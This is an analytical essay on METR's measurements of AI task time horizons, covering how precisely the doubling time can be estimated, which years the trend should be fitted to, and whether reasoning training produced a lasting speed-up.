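Faisal and Newsroom America both describe METR's original chart as showing a doubling every four months, but it showed a doubling every seven. The four-month figure comes from later fits to recent models. This error makes the new 3.6-month figure hard to interpret, because it implies a growth rate nearly twice as high as the seven-month figure does but only slightly higher than the four-month figure does.

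Each comparison is valid only if both estimates cover models released over the same period. If the 3.6 months covers models since 2023, the growth rate is about 18% faster than in METR's October fit. If it covers models since 2024, the growth rate is about 19% slower than the one implied by the 88.6-day doubling time that METR reported in January. Faisal gives neither the period nor a confidence interval, so it is unclear from this figure whether growth sped up or slowed down during 2026. The figure does fall inside the October interval of 104 to 158 days, which suggests that the estimate for recent models held up when METR added longer tasks.

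The horizons of the newest models provide a rough check on these estimates. Faisal reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means a 40-hour horizon, it is 2.9 doublings above the 5.3 hours of Opus 4.5. METR published the update just under a year after Anthropic released Opus 4.5, so the doubling time over that period was at most 124 days. Measured from Opus 4.6, which had a 12-hour horizon in February 2026, the horizon doubled 1.7 times in at most nine and a half months, so the doubling time was at most 166 days.

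Both limits are consistent with a doubling time of 110 days and shorter than seven months, although the second is weak. If "about a work week" meant 30 hours, the limit from Opus 4.6 would rise to 218 days and would no longer rule out a seven-month doubling time. The comparison also mixes measurements from different task suites, and the change from TH1 to TH1.1 showed how much a change of suite alone can shift a model's horizon.

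With a doubling time of 110 days, a forecast starting from Opus 4.5 reaches a one-work-month horizon in late May 2027, between the February and September dates from the two recent windows of TH1.1. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon really is 40 hours, about two doublings remain. Those would take a little over seven months from its release at 110 days each, or about 13 months at the long-window rate.

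## How precisely can the doubling time be measured?

METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 on TH1.1, 107 to 161 days, reflects uncertainty from the choice of tasks in the suite. It leaves out errors in the human completion times, the choice of curve and the shortage of very long tasks. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the slope of the trend, and so doesn't change the doubling time, but an error that grows with task length or mostly affects the newest models changes both.

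### Shifting the line and tilting it

Suppose the errors follow a simple rule, so that a model with a true horizon *h* gets

measured horizon = *c* × *h*^*k*

The base-2 logarithm of this is log₂ *c* + *k* × log₂ *h*. METR fits its line to logarithms, so *c* shifts every point by the same amount, while *k* multiplies the slope. The measured doubling time is therefore the true one divided by *k*.

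METR's way of averaging human times is an example of *c*. Kwa estimates in METR's January 2026 note that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher than the geometric means METR uses. With ordinary averages, every horizon would be about a third of a doubling longer. At 130.8 days per doubling, every forecast date would come six weeks earlier, but the doubling time would not change.

Jonas Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) describes a much larger error of the same kind. Tasks that take people equally long differ a lot in difficulty, and the hard ones lower a horizon more than the easy ones raise it. Moss concludes that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. That is 3.3 doublings, but it moves forecast dates by no more than about a year because it shifts the whole trend line. In March 2026, Alexander Barry tested other ways of fitting the curves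 for METR and got 80% horizons for recent models that were up to twice as long as METR's. The 80% horizons are therefore an unreliable basis for a forecast, even if their trend is sound.

Kwa puts the range of task lengths at roughly a factor of 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If the longest tasks take people half as long as METR recorded, the times for the shortest tasks are right, and the error grows evenly in between, the true range would be 12.3 doublings. This would make *k* 1.08, and the measured doubling time would be 8% too short. Kwa argues that because the range is so wide, even an error tied to task length would hardly affect the doubling time.

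That argument is weaker for recent models, which occupy only the upper half of the scale. Kwa reports a concern of his colleague Tom Cunningham that METR has no timed human attempts for most of the longer tasks, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025. The table shows the effect if the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is half of what METR measured while the earlier models' horizons are right.

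| Stretch | Doublings measured | Days per doubling | Days per doubling if Opus 4.5's horizon is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) to Opus 4.5 | 13.2 | 187 | 202 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 151 | 179 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) to Opus 4.5 | 6.0 | 93 | 112 |

The same error lengthens the doubling time by 8% over the full period and by about 20% over the shortest one. It would also remove nearly half of the apparent speed-up since GPT-4, which falls from 24% to 13% relative to the full period. Removing all of that speed-up would take a fourfold error in the longest tasks, and removing the one since GPT-4o would take a fifteenfold error. (These figures use only the first and last model of each stretch, which exaggerates the influence of Opus 4.5. METR's fits would move less.)

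The long-window estimate also has a weak point at the short end of the scale, because it depends on GPT-2's horizon. Using only GPT-2 and Opus 4.5, the doubling time is 163 days if GPT-2's horizon is half a second and 196 days if it is three seconds. The difference is smaller when the other models are included in the fit, and Kwa writes that the choice doesn't matter because the slope is "pretty similar".

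### Uncertain human times

METR's fits treat each task's human time as exact, although many of these times come from a handful of attempts or an expert's guess. In a reanalysis published on 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler included this uncertainty in the doubling-time estimate, accounting for the small number of attempts, failed attempts, and tasks that nobody completed. The largest resulting change was just under 10%, or at most 13 days on a doubling time of 130.8 days. That is smaller than either margin of METR's own interval, which extends 24 days below the estimate and 30 days above it.

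The confidence intervals of the horizons widened by 14%. The horizons may be off by a factor of 2.3, the typical difference between one person and another, and this error is *c* in the formula. Counting failed attempts also multiplies all the horizons by roughly the same factor, raising them by 28% to 47%. Even if GPT-4 had the smallest increase and Opus 4.5 the largest, the number of doublings between them would change by 0.2 out of 6.5, or 3%.

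METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the recorded times for hard tasks are shorter than an average contractor would need, and METR's estimates of the best models' horizons are too low. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and asked METR for the data to do so. If the people who did the long tasks were one and a half times as fast as those who did the short ones, Opus 4.5's true horizon would be eight hours, and the doubling time since GPT-4 would be 139 days instead of 151.

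The testers' skill may vary with the task. METR notes that its contractors on software tasks have more experience than those on machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, but this difference is between subjects and may be unrelated to difficulty. Discarding failed attempts could produce the same bias, because only the strongest people may succeed on the hardest tasks.

Random noise in the human times probably pushes the other way. Barry estimated its size by comparing different people's times on the same task, and experts' estimates with measured times. About 80% of single attempts were within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of the experts' estimates were within a factor of four. Averaging over several attempts reduces the noise, but most of the longest tasks have no attempts to average.

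Noise of this size can bias the trend because it does not affect all task lengths equally. The tasks with the longest recorded times rank there partly because noise made those times too high. Barry therefore expects METR to overestimate the horizons of the most capable models. To estimate the effect, he added extra noise to the human times, observed how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, while the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5 barely changed.

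This correction lowers only the newest models' horizons, so it makes the trend less steep. The doubling time from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 rises 9%, from 138 days to 151. Barry is cautious about this estimate because the method extrapolates to a situation with no data, and he could not rule out a reduction in Opus 4.6's horizon of anywhere from nothing to 60%. In a simpler test, he treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. Recent horizons fell by only 10% to 15%, so the high values are not due to a few tasks whose lengths were wildly overestimated.

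### The thin top of the scale

TH1.1 has more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or more as TH1, but only five of them have measured human times, down from six. The extra tasks helped lower the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval from 4.4 times its estimated horizon on TH1 to 2.3 times on TH1.1. But no task takes longer than 30 hours, and the best models can now do many of them. By Cotra's count, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably.

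To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that length. It has few tasks longer than 12 hours and none longer than 30 hours. The fitted curve can still cross 50% beyond the longest tasks, but the crossing point then depends on how steeply the curve falls across the shorter ones. This is why METR warns about measurements above 16 hours.

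Near this limit, improving a model's results can lower its estimated horizon. Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, including the few it had actually failed, and its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. METR's fitting method heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong, so a few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, so it falls to 50% at a shorter task length.

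The regularization mistake that METR corrected on 3 March 2026 worked in a similar way. METR's program chose *h* and *β* to maximize the fit to the results minus a penalty that grew with the square of *β*. The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow. Strong models succeed on most of the suite, so a shallower curve put their horizons too high, while it tended to put weak models' horizons too low. The mistake therefore made the trend too steep.

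The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had little effect on the trend. A 20% cut is a third of a doubling, and Opus 4.6's horizon is 7.7 doublings above GPT-4's, so the mistake shortened the estimated doubling time between them by roughly 4%, or about six days.

The choice of tasks changed Opus 4.6's horizon by more. About 15% of TH1.1's tasks are public, so AI companies may have trained on them. When Barry used only the private tasks, most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of them, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. Barry thinks the scores are genuine, because Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at this kind of optimization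 work. Even so, a handful of tasks accounts for three quarters of a doubling in the horizon of the best model at the time.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in task difficulty might explain the speed-up in 2024. If the best models were passing through that range then, a modest gain in ability could have produced a large rise in measured horizon.

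To find the flat stretch, they estimated each task's difficulty from which of the 26 AI models solved it. They then related difficulty to human time with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, and required only that difficulty never fall as human time rises. To check the result, they fitted the curve to some families of tasks and predicted success on the others. Their curves predicted better than straight-line fits on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement came from six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new horizons for those models fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the curved and straight fits were nearly the same.

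The timing fits the explanation at first. On TH1.1, METR estimated horizons of about 3.5 minutes for both 2023 versions of GPT-4, 5 or 6 minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. The flat stretch therefore began by early 2023 and ended between May 2024 and February 2025. The models released between those two dates included the first two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview and o1. Horizons hardly moved for 14 months and then doubled about every 80 days for nine months.

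But growth stayed fast after the models had left the flat stretch. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 60 minutes to 320, doubling every 113 days, and all of that rise was above 30 minutes. Easy progress across the flat stretch could help explain why 2024 looks faster than 2025 on TH1.1, but not why 2025 was faster than the long-run trend. Greenblatt's estimates on the older suite fit this explanation even less well, because they show slower growth in 2024 than in 2025, with doubling times of 185 and 135 days.

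The crossing probably explains little of the pace in 2024 either. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly from its successes across the whole suite, without converting it into human time. After they rescaled the abilities to the units of METR's chart, the two series were almost identical, with an *R*² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). Rescaling shifts and stretches the whole series evenly, so it could not have hidden or created a bend in 2024. Because the series spans some 14 doublings, an *R*² that high leaves a typical mismatch of roughly a quarter of a doubling, which is small compared with the rise of about 3.6 doublings between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

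METR seems to have avoided the problem by accident. Its straight-line method uses a model's results on every task, and the flat stretch covers only part of the suite, so the resulting horizons behave like a measure of general ability. For a model like GPT-4o, METR's figure is a questionable estimate of how long a task the model can do, but a good indication of where it stands between earlier and later models, and the doubling time depends only on these relative positions. The flat stretch would have more effect on a trend fitted to Nguyen and Fithian's horizons, since a small gain in ability there can raise a model's horizon from a few minutes to half an hour.

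Nguyen and Fithian warn that longer tasks could contain another flat stretch, or an unusually steep one. The existing data cannot rule this out, because they stop at 30 hours.

### What the confidence intervals cover

METR gets its intervals by bootstrapping. It resamples families of related tasks, then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks. It refits the horizon on each resampled suite and reports the middle 95% of the results. On TH1, the interval for Opus 4.5 was 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa explains the lower end as the value the horizon would fall below in 2.5% of such draws.

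The intervals therefore cover both the luck of the task selection, which Barry considers the most important source of uncertainty in the horizons, and the randomness of individual runs. This randomness is smaller than one would expect from the number of runs, since a model that solves a task once usually solves it again. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Ten more runs of the same task therefore add little information compared with ten more tasks.

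Models are tested on the same tasks, so the errors in their time horizon estimates tend to be in the same direction. The intervals for single models can therefore make growth look more uncertain than it is. If the estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 are both too high by a factor of two, the 2.4 doublings between them are still correct. If one is too high by a factor of two and the other too low by the same factor, the true number of doublings is 0.4 or 4.4.

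The intervals don't include uncertainty in the human times or in the shape of the curve. Barry tried about a dozen other curves and fitting methods on Opus 4.6, and the reasonable ones gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. The version that best predicted results on unseen tasks used the same *β* for all models and put Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours instead of 12. METR concluded from these tests that most reasonable changes lower the 50% horizons of recent models, though the horizons usually stay within the published intervals.

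Most of these changes lengthen the estimated doubling time because they lower the newest models' time horizons more than the older models'. The main change that would shorten it is correcting for the bias from stronger testers on harder tasks, which nobody has measured. METR's interval of 107 to 161 days is therefore probably a little too low, and the true value is more likely to be above 131 days than below it.

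Combining Barry's corrections by using only the private tasks and adjusting for noise in the human times lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the published figure. The doubling time from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 then rises from 138 days to about 163, still well below the long-window estimate of 196.5 days. So the finding that progress since 2023 has been faster than one doubling every seven months holds even under a fairly pessimistic reading of the data.

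Smaller differences in doubling time can't be measured reliably. The doubling time of about 110 days reported in November 2026 is 15% shorter than the 129 days in METR's October fit, and either of the corrections to Opus 4.6 could produce a gap of about that size. In a forecast that starts from Opus 4.6, the choice between the two figures moves the date of a one-work-month horizon by about ten weeks.

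## Which years of data should the trend be fitted to?

A fitted doubling time is an average over the years that go into it. A fit that starts in 2019 mixes several sources of progress, from larger training runs to the recent use of reinforcement learning on long tasks. If only the newest of these drives future progress, including the older models shifts the estimate towards an outdated rate. Fitting just the last year or two avoids this but leaves only a handful of noisy measurements.

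The cost of a short window follows from the formula for the uncertainty of a fitted slope:

standard error of the slope = σ / √( Σ (tᵢ − t̄)² )

Here σ is the typical scatter of the models around the line, the tᵢ are their release dates, and t̄ is the average date. A longer window makes the sum larger because it includes more models and because their release dates are further from the average. By the end of 2024, the TH1 suite had ten frontier models, five of them released that year. If models scatter around the line by half a doubling, the standard error is about 5% of the slope when the line is fitted to all ten models and about 33% when it is fitted only to the five from 2024.

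*SynForecast* (2026) tested forecasting methods on 300 artificial monthly series, adding a sudden jump at a chosen date and leaving everything else unchanged. A method fitted to the whole history lost a little accuracy from any jump at least six months back. A method that used only the last 18 months was almost unaffected by older jumps but did badly when the jump fell inside its window. The jumps were in level rather than slope, and each series had 144 points, compared with about a dozen for time horizons. Still, a short window helps most if it starts after the break, and METR's window from 2023 includes more than a year of data from before most analysts think the pace changed.

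### Finding a break after seeing the data

One way to choose the years is to find the date when the trend changed and fit only the later models. Three analyses of METR's data have tried this, and they disagree about the date. *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations*, a forum post, used software to find the best break and got March 2024 for the 50% horizons and April 2024 for the 80% horizons. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* removed a random 20% of the models, refitted, and repeated this a few thousand times. The median break was in late April 2024, but in about one fit in twenty it was at the start of 2023 or earlier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, put the break in October 2024 in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with growth 40% faster afterwards.

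Two lines always fit at least as well as one. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026), a paper on testing for faster warming, explains that a two-line model can reproduce a single line by giving both halves the same slope, so it can never do worse. Analysts therefore use penalised measures of fit, which add a cost for each extra parameter:

AIC = n × ln(S/n) + 2k

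BIC = n × ln(S/n) + k × ln n

*S* is the sum of squared distances from the line, *n* is the number of models and *k* is the number of fitted parameters. Lower AIC and BIC values are better. Epoch AI applied both to its Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, using 17 frontier points. Adding a break in April 2024 to the trend lowered the AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and the BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. The odds in favor of the break are therefore 13.5 to 1 by AIC and 5.7 to 1 by BIC.

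These odds are too high. With 17 points and four parameters, AIC needs its standard small-sample correction, which cuts its odds to about 4 to 1. A larger problem is that Epoch AI tried 5,000 candidate break dates and kept the best one, while AIC's penalty treats the break date like any other parameter. A test that wrongly finds a break 5% of the time at one date chosen in advance would wrongly find at least one about 40% of the time across ten independent dates. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so searching 5,000 of them raises the false-positive rate less than 5,000 independent tests would, but it still raises it. Analysts also looked for a break in 2024 because progress that year already looked fast.

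Epoch AI resampled its data 2,000 times, and a trend with a break beat a straight one on AIC in 90% of the resamples and on BIC in about 80%. This shows that the bend doesn't depend on one or two AI models. It doesn't show how often a search would find an equally good bend if the true trend were straight, because every resample is drawn from data that already contain the bend. A fairer test would simulate straight-line data with the same scatter, run the same search on them, and count how often a break of that size appears. None of the three analyses reports such a test. Kwa and colleagues had asked for a formal test of a 2024 slope change because they could not tell whether it was noise.

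One commenter on the forum post about the METR trend suggested starting from prior odds, for example 4 to 1 in favour of a single line, and then updating them. Epoch AI's evidence favours a break by 5.7 to 1, so the updated odds would be only about 1.4 to 1 in favour of a break.

Even if the data really do reject a single straight line, that does not prove there was a break. The temperature paper proves that, with enough data, a break test will almost always reject a single line when the true trend is a smooth upward curve. Epoch AI notes that it did not compare its two lines with smooth growth. *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations* did, and found that two lines did better than a curve. The difference matters because the doubling time stays constant after a break but keeps shrinking along a curve.

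New models are better evidence of whether growth has sped up than any search of old ones. METR raised the possibility of faster growth in March 2025, when the best model it had measured was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. From that model to Claude Opus 4.5 in November, the time horizon doubled every 115 days on TH1, the suite METR was already using in March. Because METR raised the possibility before the later models came out, nobody could have chosen the date to fit their results.

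### Four ways to use the old models

A forecaster can fit one line, fit two lines with an estimated break, give old models less weight, or mix the forecasts from a long window and a recent one. One can compare these options fairly by fitting each to the models available at some past date and checking how well it predicts later models. The table shows the results of this test on METR's TH1 horizons, which Epoch AI republishes. Each option was fitted to the ten frontier models from before 2025 and checked against the seven from 2025. The ratio is the measured horizon divided by the predicted one, so a ratio above 1 means the forecast was too low.

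| Method | Doubling time | Median ratio | Typical error, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line, 2019–2024 | 216 days | 1.90 | 1.06 |
| One line, 2023–2024 | 230 days | 1.95 | 1.10 |
| One line, 2024 only | 119 days | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| Two lines, estimated break | 186 days after the break | 1.49 | 0.70 |
| One line, weight halving with each year of age | 200 days | 1.64 | 0.85 |
| Equal mixture of 2019–2024 and 2024 only | 216 and 119 days | 1.25 | 0.45 |

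The long window gave forecasts that were too low by about a factor of two, and starting in 2023 did not help. The window from 2024 alone gave the most accurate forecasts, though they were slightly too high.

With data up to the end of 2024, the search for a break wrongly places it in March 2022, when GPT-3.5 came out, and both AIC and BIC prefer a single line. A forecaster who followed the penalised fit would have kept the long-window estimate of 216 days. Searches settled on 2024 only after the 2025 models came out. Penalised fit detects a change of pace late because it needs several models after the change before the improvement in fit outweighs the penalty for extra parameters.

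A forecaster who gives old models less weight doesn't have to choose a break date, but still has to choose how fast the weights fall. Halving the weights every year changed the doubling time by only 16 days, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 affect the slope even with small weights.

The success of the 2024 window is partly luck. It rests on five models, and leaving out GPT-4o changes its doubling time from 119 days to 166, while the long window's estimate changes only from 216 days to 213. The equal mixture did almost as well as the best window, and the forecaster didn't need to know in advance which window was best. But all of these results come from one year of fast growth, and in a slower year the ranking would probably have been reversed.

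Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) made a more thorough comparison of eight kinds of trend on TH1.1 and three other measures. These included a single line, a line with a break chosen by BIC, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and several curves. Starting with the models available in January 2024, it fitted each trend, predicted the results of models released in the next six months, then added one more model and repeated the process. It also left out individual models to see whether the ranking of the trends changed.

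Separate lines for reasoning and other models did best on three of the four measures, including METR's. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a growth rate. Its comparison is strong evidence against fitting a single line to the data since 2023, but it provides little evidence about a line fitted since 2019, because it used no METR data from before 2023.

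### The case for a recent window

In its March 2025 post, METR wrote that there was reason to think recent trends predict future performance better than those from before 2024. Fitting the trend only to data from 2024 and 2025 moved the forecast date for month-long tasks about two and a half years earlier. The argument for using only recent data is that companies now improve models in a different way, and the new models show the effects of that change.

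The long-window estimate has also fallen, from 207 days in 2025 to about 196 in January 2026. *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard* gives about 188 days for METR's results file, with data up to April 2026. If the trend were steady and the errors random, the estimate would move in both directions. We would expect repeated falls if the trend had become faster, because a line fitted from 2019 would reflect the change only gradually as new data were added.

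Other benchmarks support the recent estimate less clearly than they seem to. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* warns that the 2024 acceleration in Epoch AI's index and in METR's horizons may come from a shared measurement artefact, in which case the two do not confirm each other. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems where models get only five attempts and no outside tools. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates a doubling time of 4.8 months since 2023, close to METR's recent figure. But the doubling time slowed from about 3.8 months between GPT-4 and o1-preview to 6.5 months between o1-preview and Claude Opus 4.6. A language model also predicted how long the tasks take humans, which may distort the pace.

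### The case for the long window

Kwa and colleagues found that a two-parameter exponential explains at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon from 2019 to 2025. They argued that with 12 frontier models, a more flexible curve would be more likely to fit noise than to improve the forecast. Companies changed their methods several times during that period, and the average pace held up reasonably well. A forecaster who expects more such changes, some of them disappointing, has a reason to use an average over a period that includes several.

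The paper also reports an early fit to nine AI models from 2023 and 2024, which gave a doubling time of about six months. Fitting only the 2024 models gave about three months. The researchers judged that no extrapolation from those data would be robust, so they extended the trend back to GPT-2.

A trend fitted to a short span of data can change sharply within days. On TH1, o3 had a horizon of 91 minutes in April 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released on 19 November, had 162. A line through those two models gives a doubling time of 263 days, which looks like a return to the old pace or slower. Five days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 289 minutes. The doubling time from o3 to Opus 4.5 is 134 days, about half the earlier estimate, although the pace of AI progress did not double in those five days.

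A recent window can also go out of date. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reported that METR had found a further speed-up on an index of benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, though METR cautioned that the cause was uncertain. If the time horizon sped up as well, even a window starting in 2024 covers two different rates of progress, and a forecaster who wants to fit only the current rate has about a year of data.

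### Forecasts made in advance

The best way to choose between the windows is to check forecasts that people made before they knew the outcome. METR's March 2025 post used the long window to forecast that AI agents would handle a wide range of week-long tasks if the six-year trend continued for another two to four years, which means between spring 2027 and spring 2029. According to Faisal's account of METR's November 2026 update, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks about a work week long. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a paper on whether companies will build their own software instead of buying it, gives the model's release date as September 2026. The long-window forecast therefore predicted this ability at least half a year too late.

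In late 2025, before METR had published a horizon for Opus 4.5, a METR staff member asked colleagues to forecast the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026. On average, they gave a 68% chance that it would exceed 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would exceed 32 hours, which implies a median of about 22 hours. Reaching 22 hours from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model with the longest published horizon at the time, requires a doubling time of about 134 days. The forecast was therefore closer to the recent pace than to the seven-month doubling time, which would have given about 11 hours. Some respondents may have already seen results for Opus 4.5. Only 10 to 12 people answered each question, and they gave about a 60% chance that METR would be able to report a comparable figure.

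Cotra's 24-hour forecast of 14 January 2026 was closer to the long-window trend. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, in Planned Obsolescence, gives her 20th percentile as about 15 hours and her 80th as about 40. Starting from a five-hour horizon in late November 2025, reaching 24 hours implies a doubling time of about 178 days, and reaching 40 hours implies about 134. She therefore gave only about a one-in-five chance to growth at least as fast as METR's estimate for models since 2023, which METR published two weeks later.

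After METR measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, Cotra guessed that the best horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, which requires a doubling time of 108 days or less from Opus 4.6. Her implied doubling time had fallen by about 40% in under two months, mostly because of one imprecisely measured model. Another reason was that AI agents had built a web browser and a C compiler, well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months. She also expected very long tasks to be easier to split into parts, which could make the horizon grow faster than exponentially.

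If "about a work week" means 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra's horizon is already above the poll's median and at about the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast. It is well below her revised figure, though later models may have raised the frontier since September. These comparisons are uncertain because METR measured GPT-6 Astra on new tasks with mostly estimated human times, while the forecasts were about horizons on something like the old suite. If the horizon were twice or half as long, a different forecast would look best.

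Malo and colleagues tested the windows more formally in October 2026. They fitted a line to the frontier models of 2023 and 2024 on TH1.1, then compared it with the eight frontier models that followed, leaving out any horizon above 16 hours. All eight were above the line, and the median model's horizon was 3.6 times as long as the line predicted. This error is larger than in the TH1 comparison above, probably in part because the later models extend into 2026, further from the fitted years.

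The eight-out-of-eight result is weaker evidence than it seems, because each frontier model sets a record and shares its measurement errors with the others. Once the series rises above an old trend line, it usually stays there. The result rules out a continuation of the 2023–2024 pace, but it doesn't support the long window, which did about as badly on TH1. The paper also warns that the choice of models and changes in the task mix may have affected the result.

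The projections for a work-week horizon are a better test of the two windows because they were published before METR's November update. The fit to data since 2023 projected December 2026, and the fit to data since 2019 projected November 2027. GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, about three months before the first date and 14 months before the second.

A forecaster who spreads weight across several doubling times can update gradually on this kind of evidence. Suppose that in January 2026 a forecaster gave equal weight to METR's three doubling times of 196.5, 130.8 and 88.6 days. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 at these rates gives horizons of about 15, 25 and 54 hours for mid-September. If the reported 40 hours is right to within about one doubling, the weights change from a third each to about 18%, 39% and 44%. The 196.5-day estimate from the long window loses almost half its weight,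 but one imprecise measurement is not enough to rule it out. Extrapolating from Opus 4.6 with the new weights, the average date for a work-month horizon is late May 2027, with about an 18% chance that it comes as late as February 2028.

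## Was reinforcement-learned reasoning a one-off jump or a lasting change of pace?

The doubling time a forecaster should use depends on why progress sped up. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, and the fastest growth on METR's chart came after that. If reasoning gave AI models a single boost, that boost is already part of today's time horizons, and growth should return to one doubling every seven months. If companies can keep improving models in the same way, the faster pace should last.

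### How reasoning training works

A company first pre-trains a language model to predict the next word across a huge amount of human writing. To turn it into a reasoning model, the company then trains it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts difficult problems, usually ones whose answers a program can check, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. The model gradually learns to write out a long chain of thought, breaking the problem into parts, checking its work and trying something else when an approach fails. Some companies also train models directly on examples of good reasoning, many of them written by other reasoning models.

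The first gains from reinforcement-learned reasoning were large for the money spent. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, o1 far outperformed its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, on science and mathematics questions without using much more training compute. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* cites an estimate that DeepSeek spent about $1 million on the reinforcement learning stage of its R1 model, while leading companies often spent tens of millions on pre-training.

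Reasoning training can lengthen time horizons in at least three ways, one of which is by making longer chains of thought useful. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the model it was probably built on. The reasoning model was somewhat better at the same length of chain of thought. It could also make good use of chains about 30 times longer, and the extra length improved performance much more than the training did at a fixed length.

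Another is error correction, which matters more the longer the task. Suppose a model makes mistakes that ruin a task at a constant rate of *λ* per hour of task length. Its chance of finishing a *t*-hour task is then e^(−*λt*), and its time horizon is (ln 2)/*λ*. If it learns to notice and repair half of these mistakes, *λ* halves and the horizon doubles. For the next doubling, it has to catch half of the mistakes that remain. (METR's fitted curves fall more gradually than this one, so the formula is only an illustration.)

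Companies can also train a model on software tasks like METR's, because a program that scores an attempt can also supply the reward.

These mechanisms don't settle how long the faster growth will last. Learning to check its work could give a model a one-time gain, while training on ever longer tasks could keep raising its time horizon for as long as companies can find the tasks and the compute.

### Three hypotheses and their dates

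Let *L*(*t*) be the base-2 logarithm of the best time horizon, *t* months after reasoning models arrived, so that *L* rises by one with each doubling. Take seven months as the old doubling time and four as the new one. The possibilities are then:

Old trend: *L*(*t*) = *L*₀ + *t*/7

One-off jump: *L*(*t*) = *L*₀ + *J* + *t*/7

Lasting change of pace: *L*(*t*) = *L*₀ + *t*/4

Temporary speed-up: *L*(*t*) = *L*₀ + *t*/4 until month *E*, then *L*₀ + *E*/4 + (*t* − *E*)/7

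*L*₀ is the starting value, *J* is the size of the jump in doublings, and *E* is the month in which the fast growth ends.

A one-off jump worth two extra doublings brings every later date forward by 14 months, the time those doublings would have taken on the old trend. A lasting change of pace saves three months on every doubling, so a target five doublings away comes 15 months earlier and one 8.6 doublings away comes about 26 months earlier.

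During a temporary speed-up from a seven-month to a four-month doubling time, time horizons gain 1/4 − 1/7 = 3/28 of a doubling on the old trend each month. This lead reaches two doublings after 18.7 months and stops growing when the fast period ends. If the fast period ran from September 2024 to early April 2026, the trend line since then would be identical to the one after a two-doubling jump. We can distinguish the two only by looking at models released during the fast period.

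These savings apply to a forecast that starts before the change. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon already includes any earlier jump, so a forecast that starts from that model should not add the jump again. The table shows the dates from that starting point, using METR's long-window doubling time of 196.5 days as the old pace and 130.8 days as the new one.

| Hypothesis | 167 hours (a work-month) | 2,000 hours (a work-year) |
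|---|---|---|
| One-off jump, already over | February 2028 | January 2030 |
| Temporary speed-up that ends in December 2026 | September 2027 | August 2029 |
| Temporary speed-up that ends in December 2027 | June 2027 | February 2029 |
| Lasting change of pace | June 2027 | September 2028 |

At these rates, each extra month of fast growth brings later milestones forward by about half a month. A forecaster with a distant target therefore needs to know both how fast the growth is and when it will slow.

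### Why the speed-up could run out

The main argument that the speed-up was temporary is that companies could increase reinforcement learning quickly only because they had started with so little of it. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025) puts the growth in total training compute at about fourfold a year. Compute for reinforcement learning grew much faster. OpenAI said it trained o3 with ten times as much compute as o1, a figure that almost certainly refers to the reasoning stage, and it released o3 only four months after o1.

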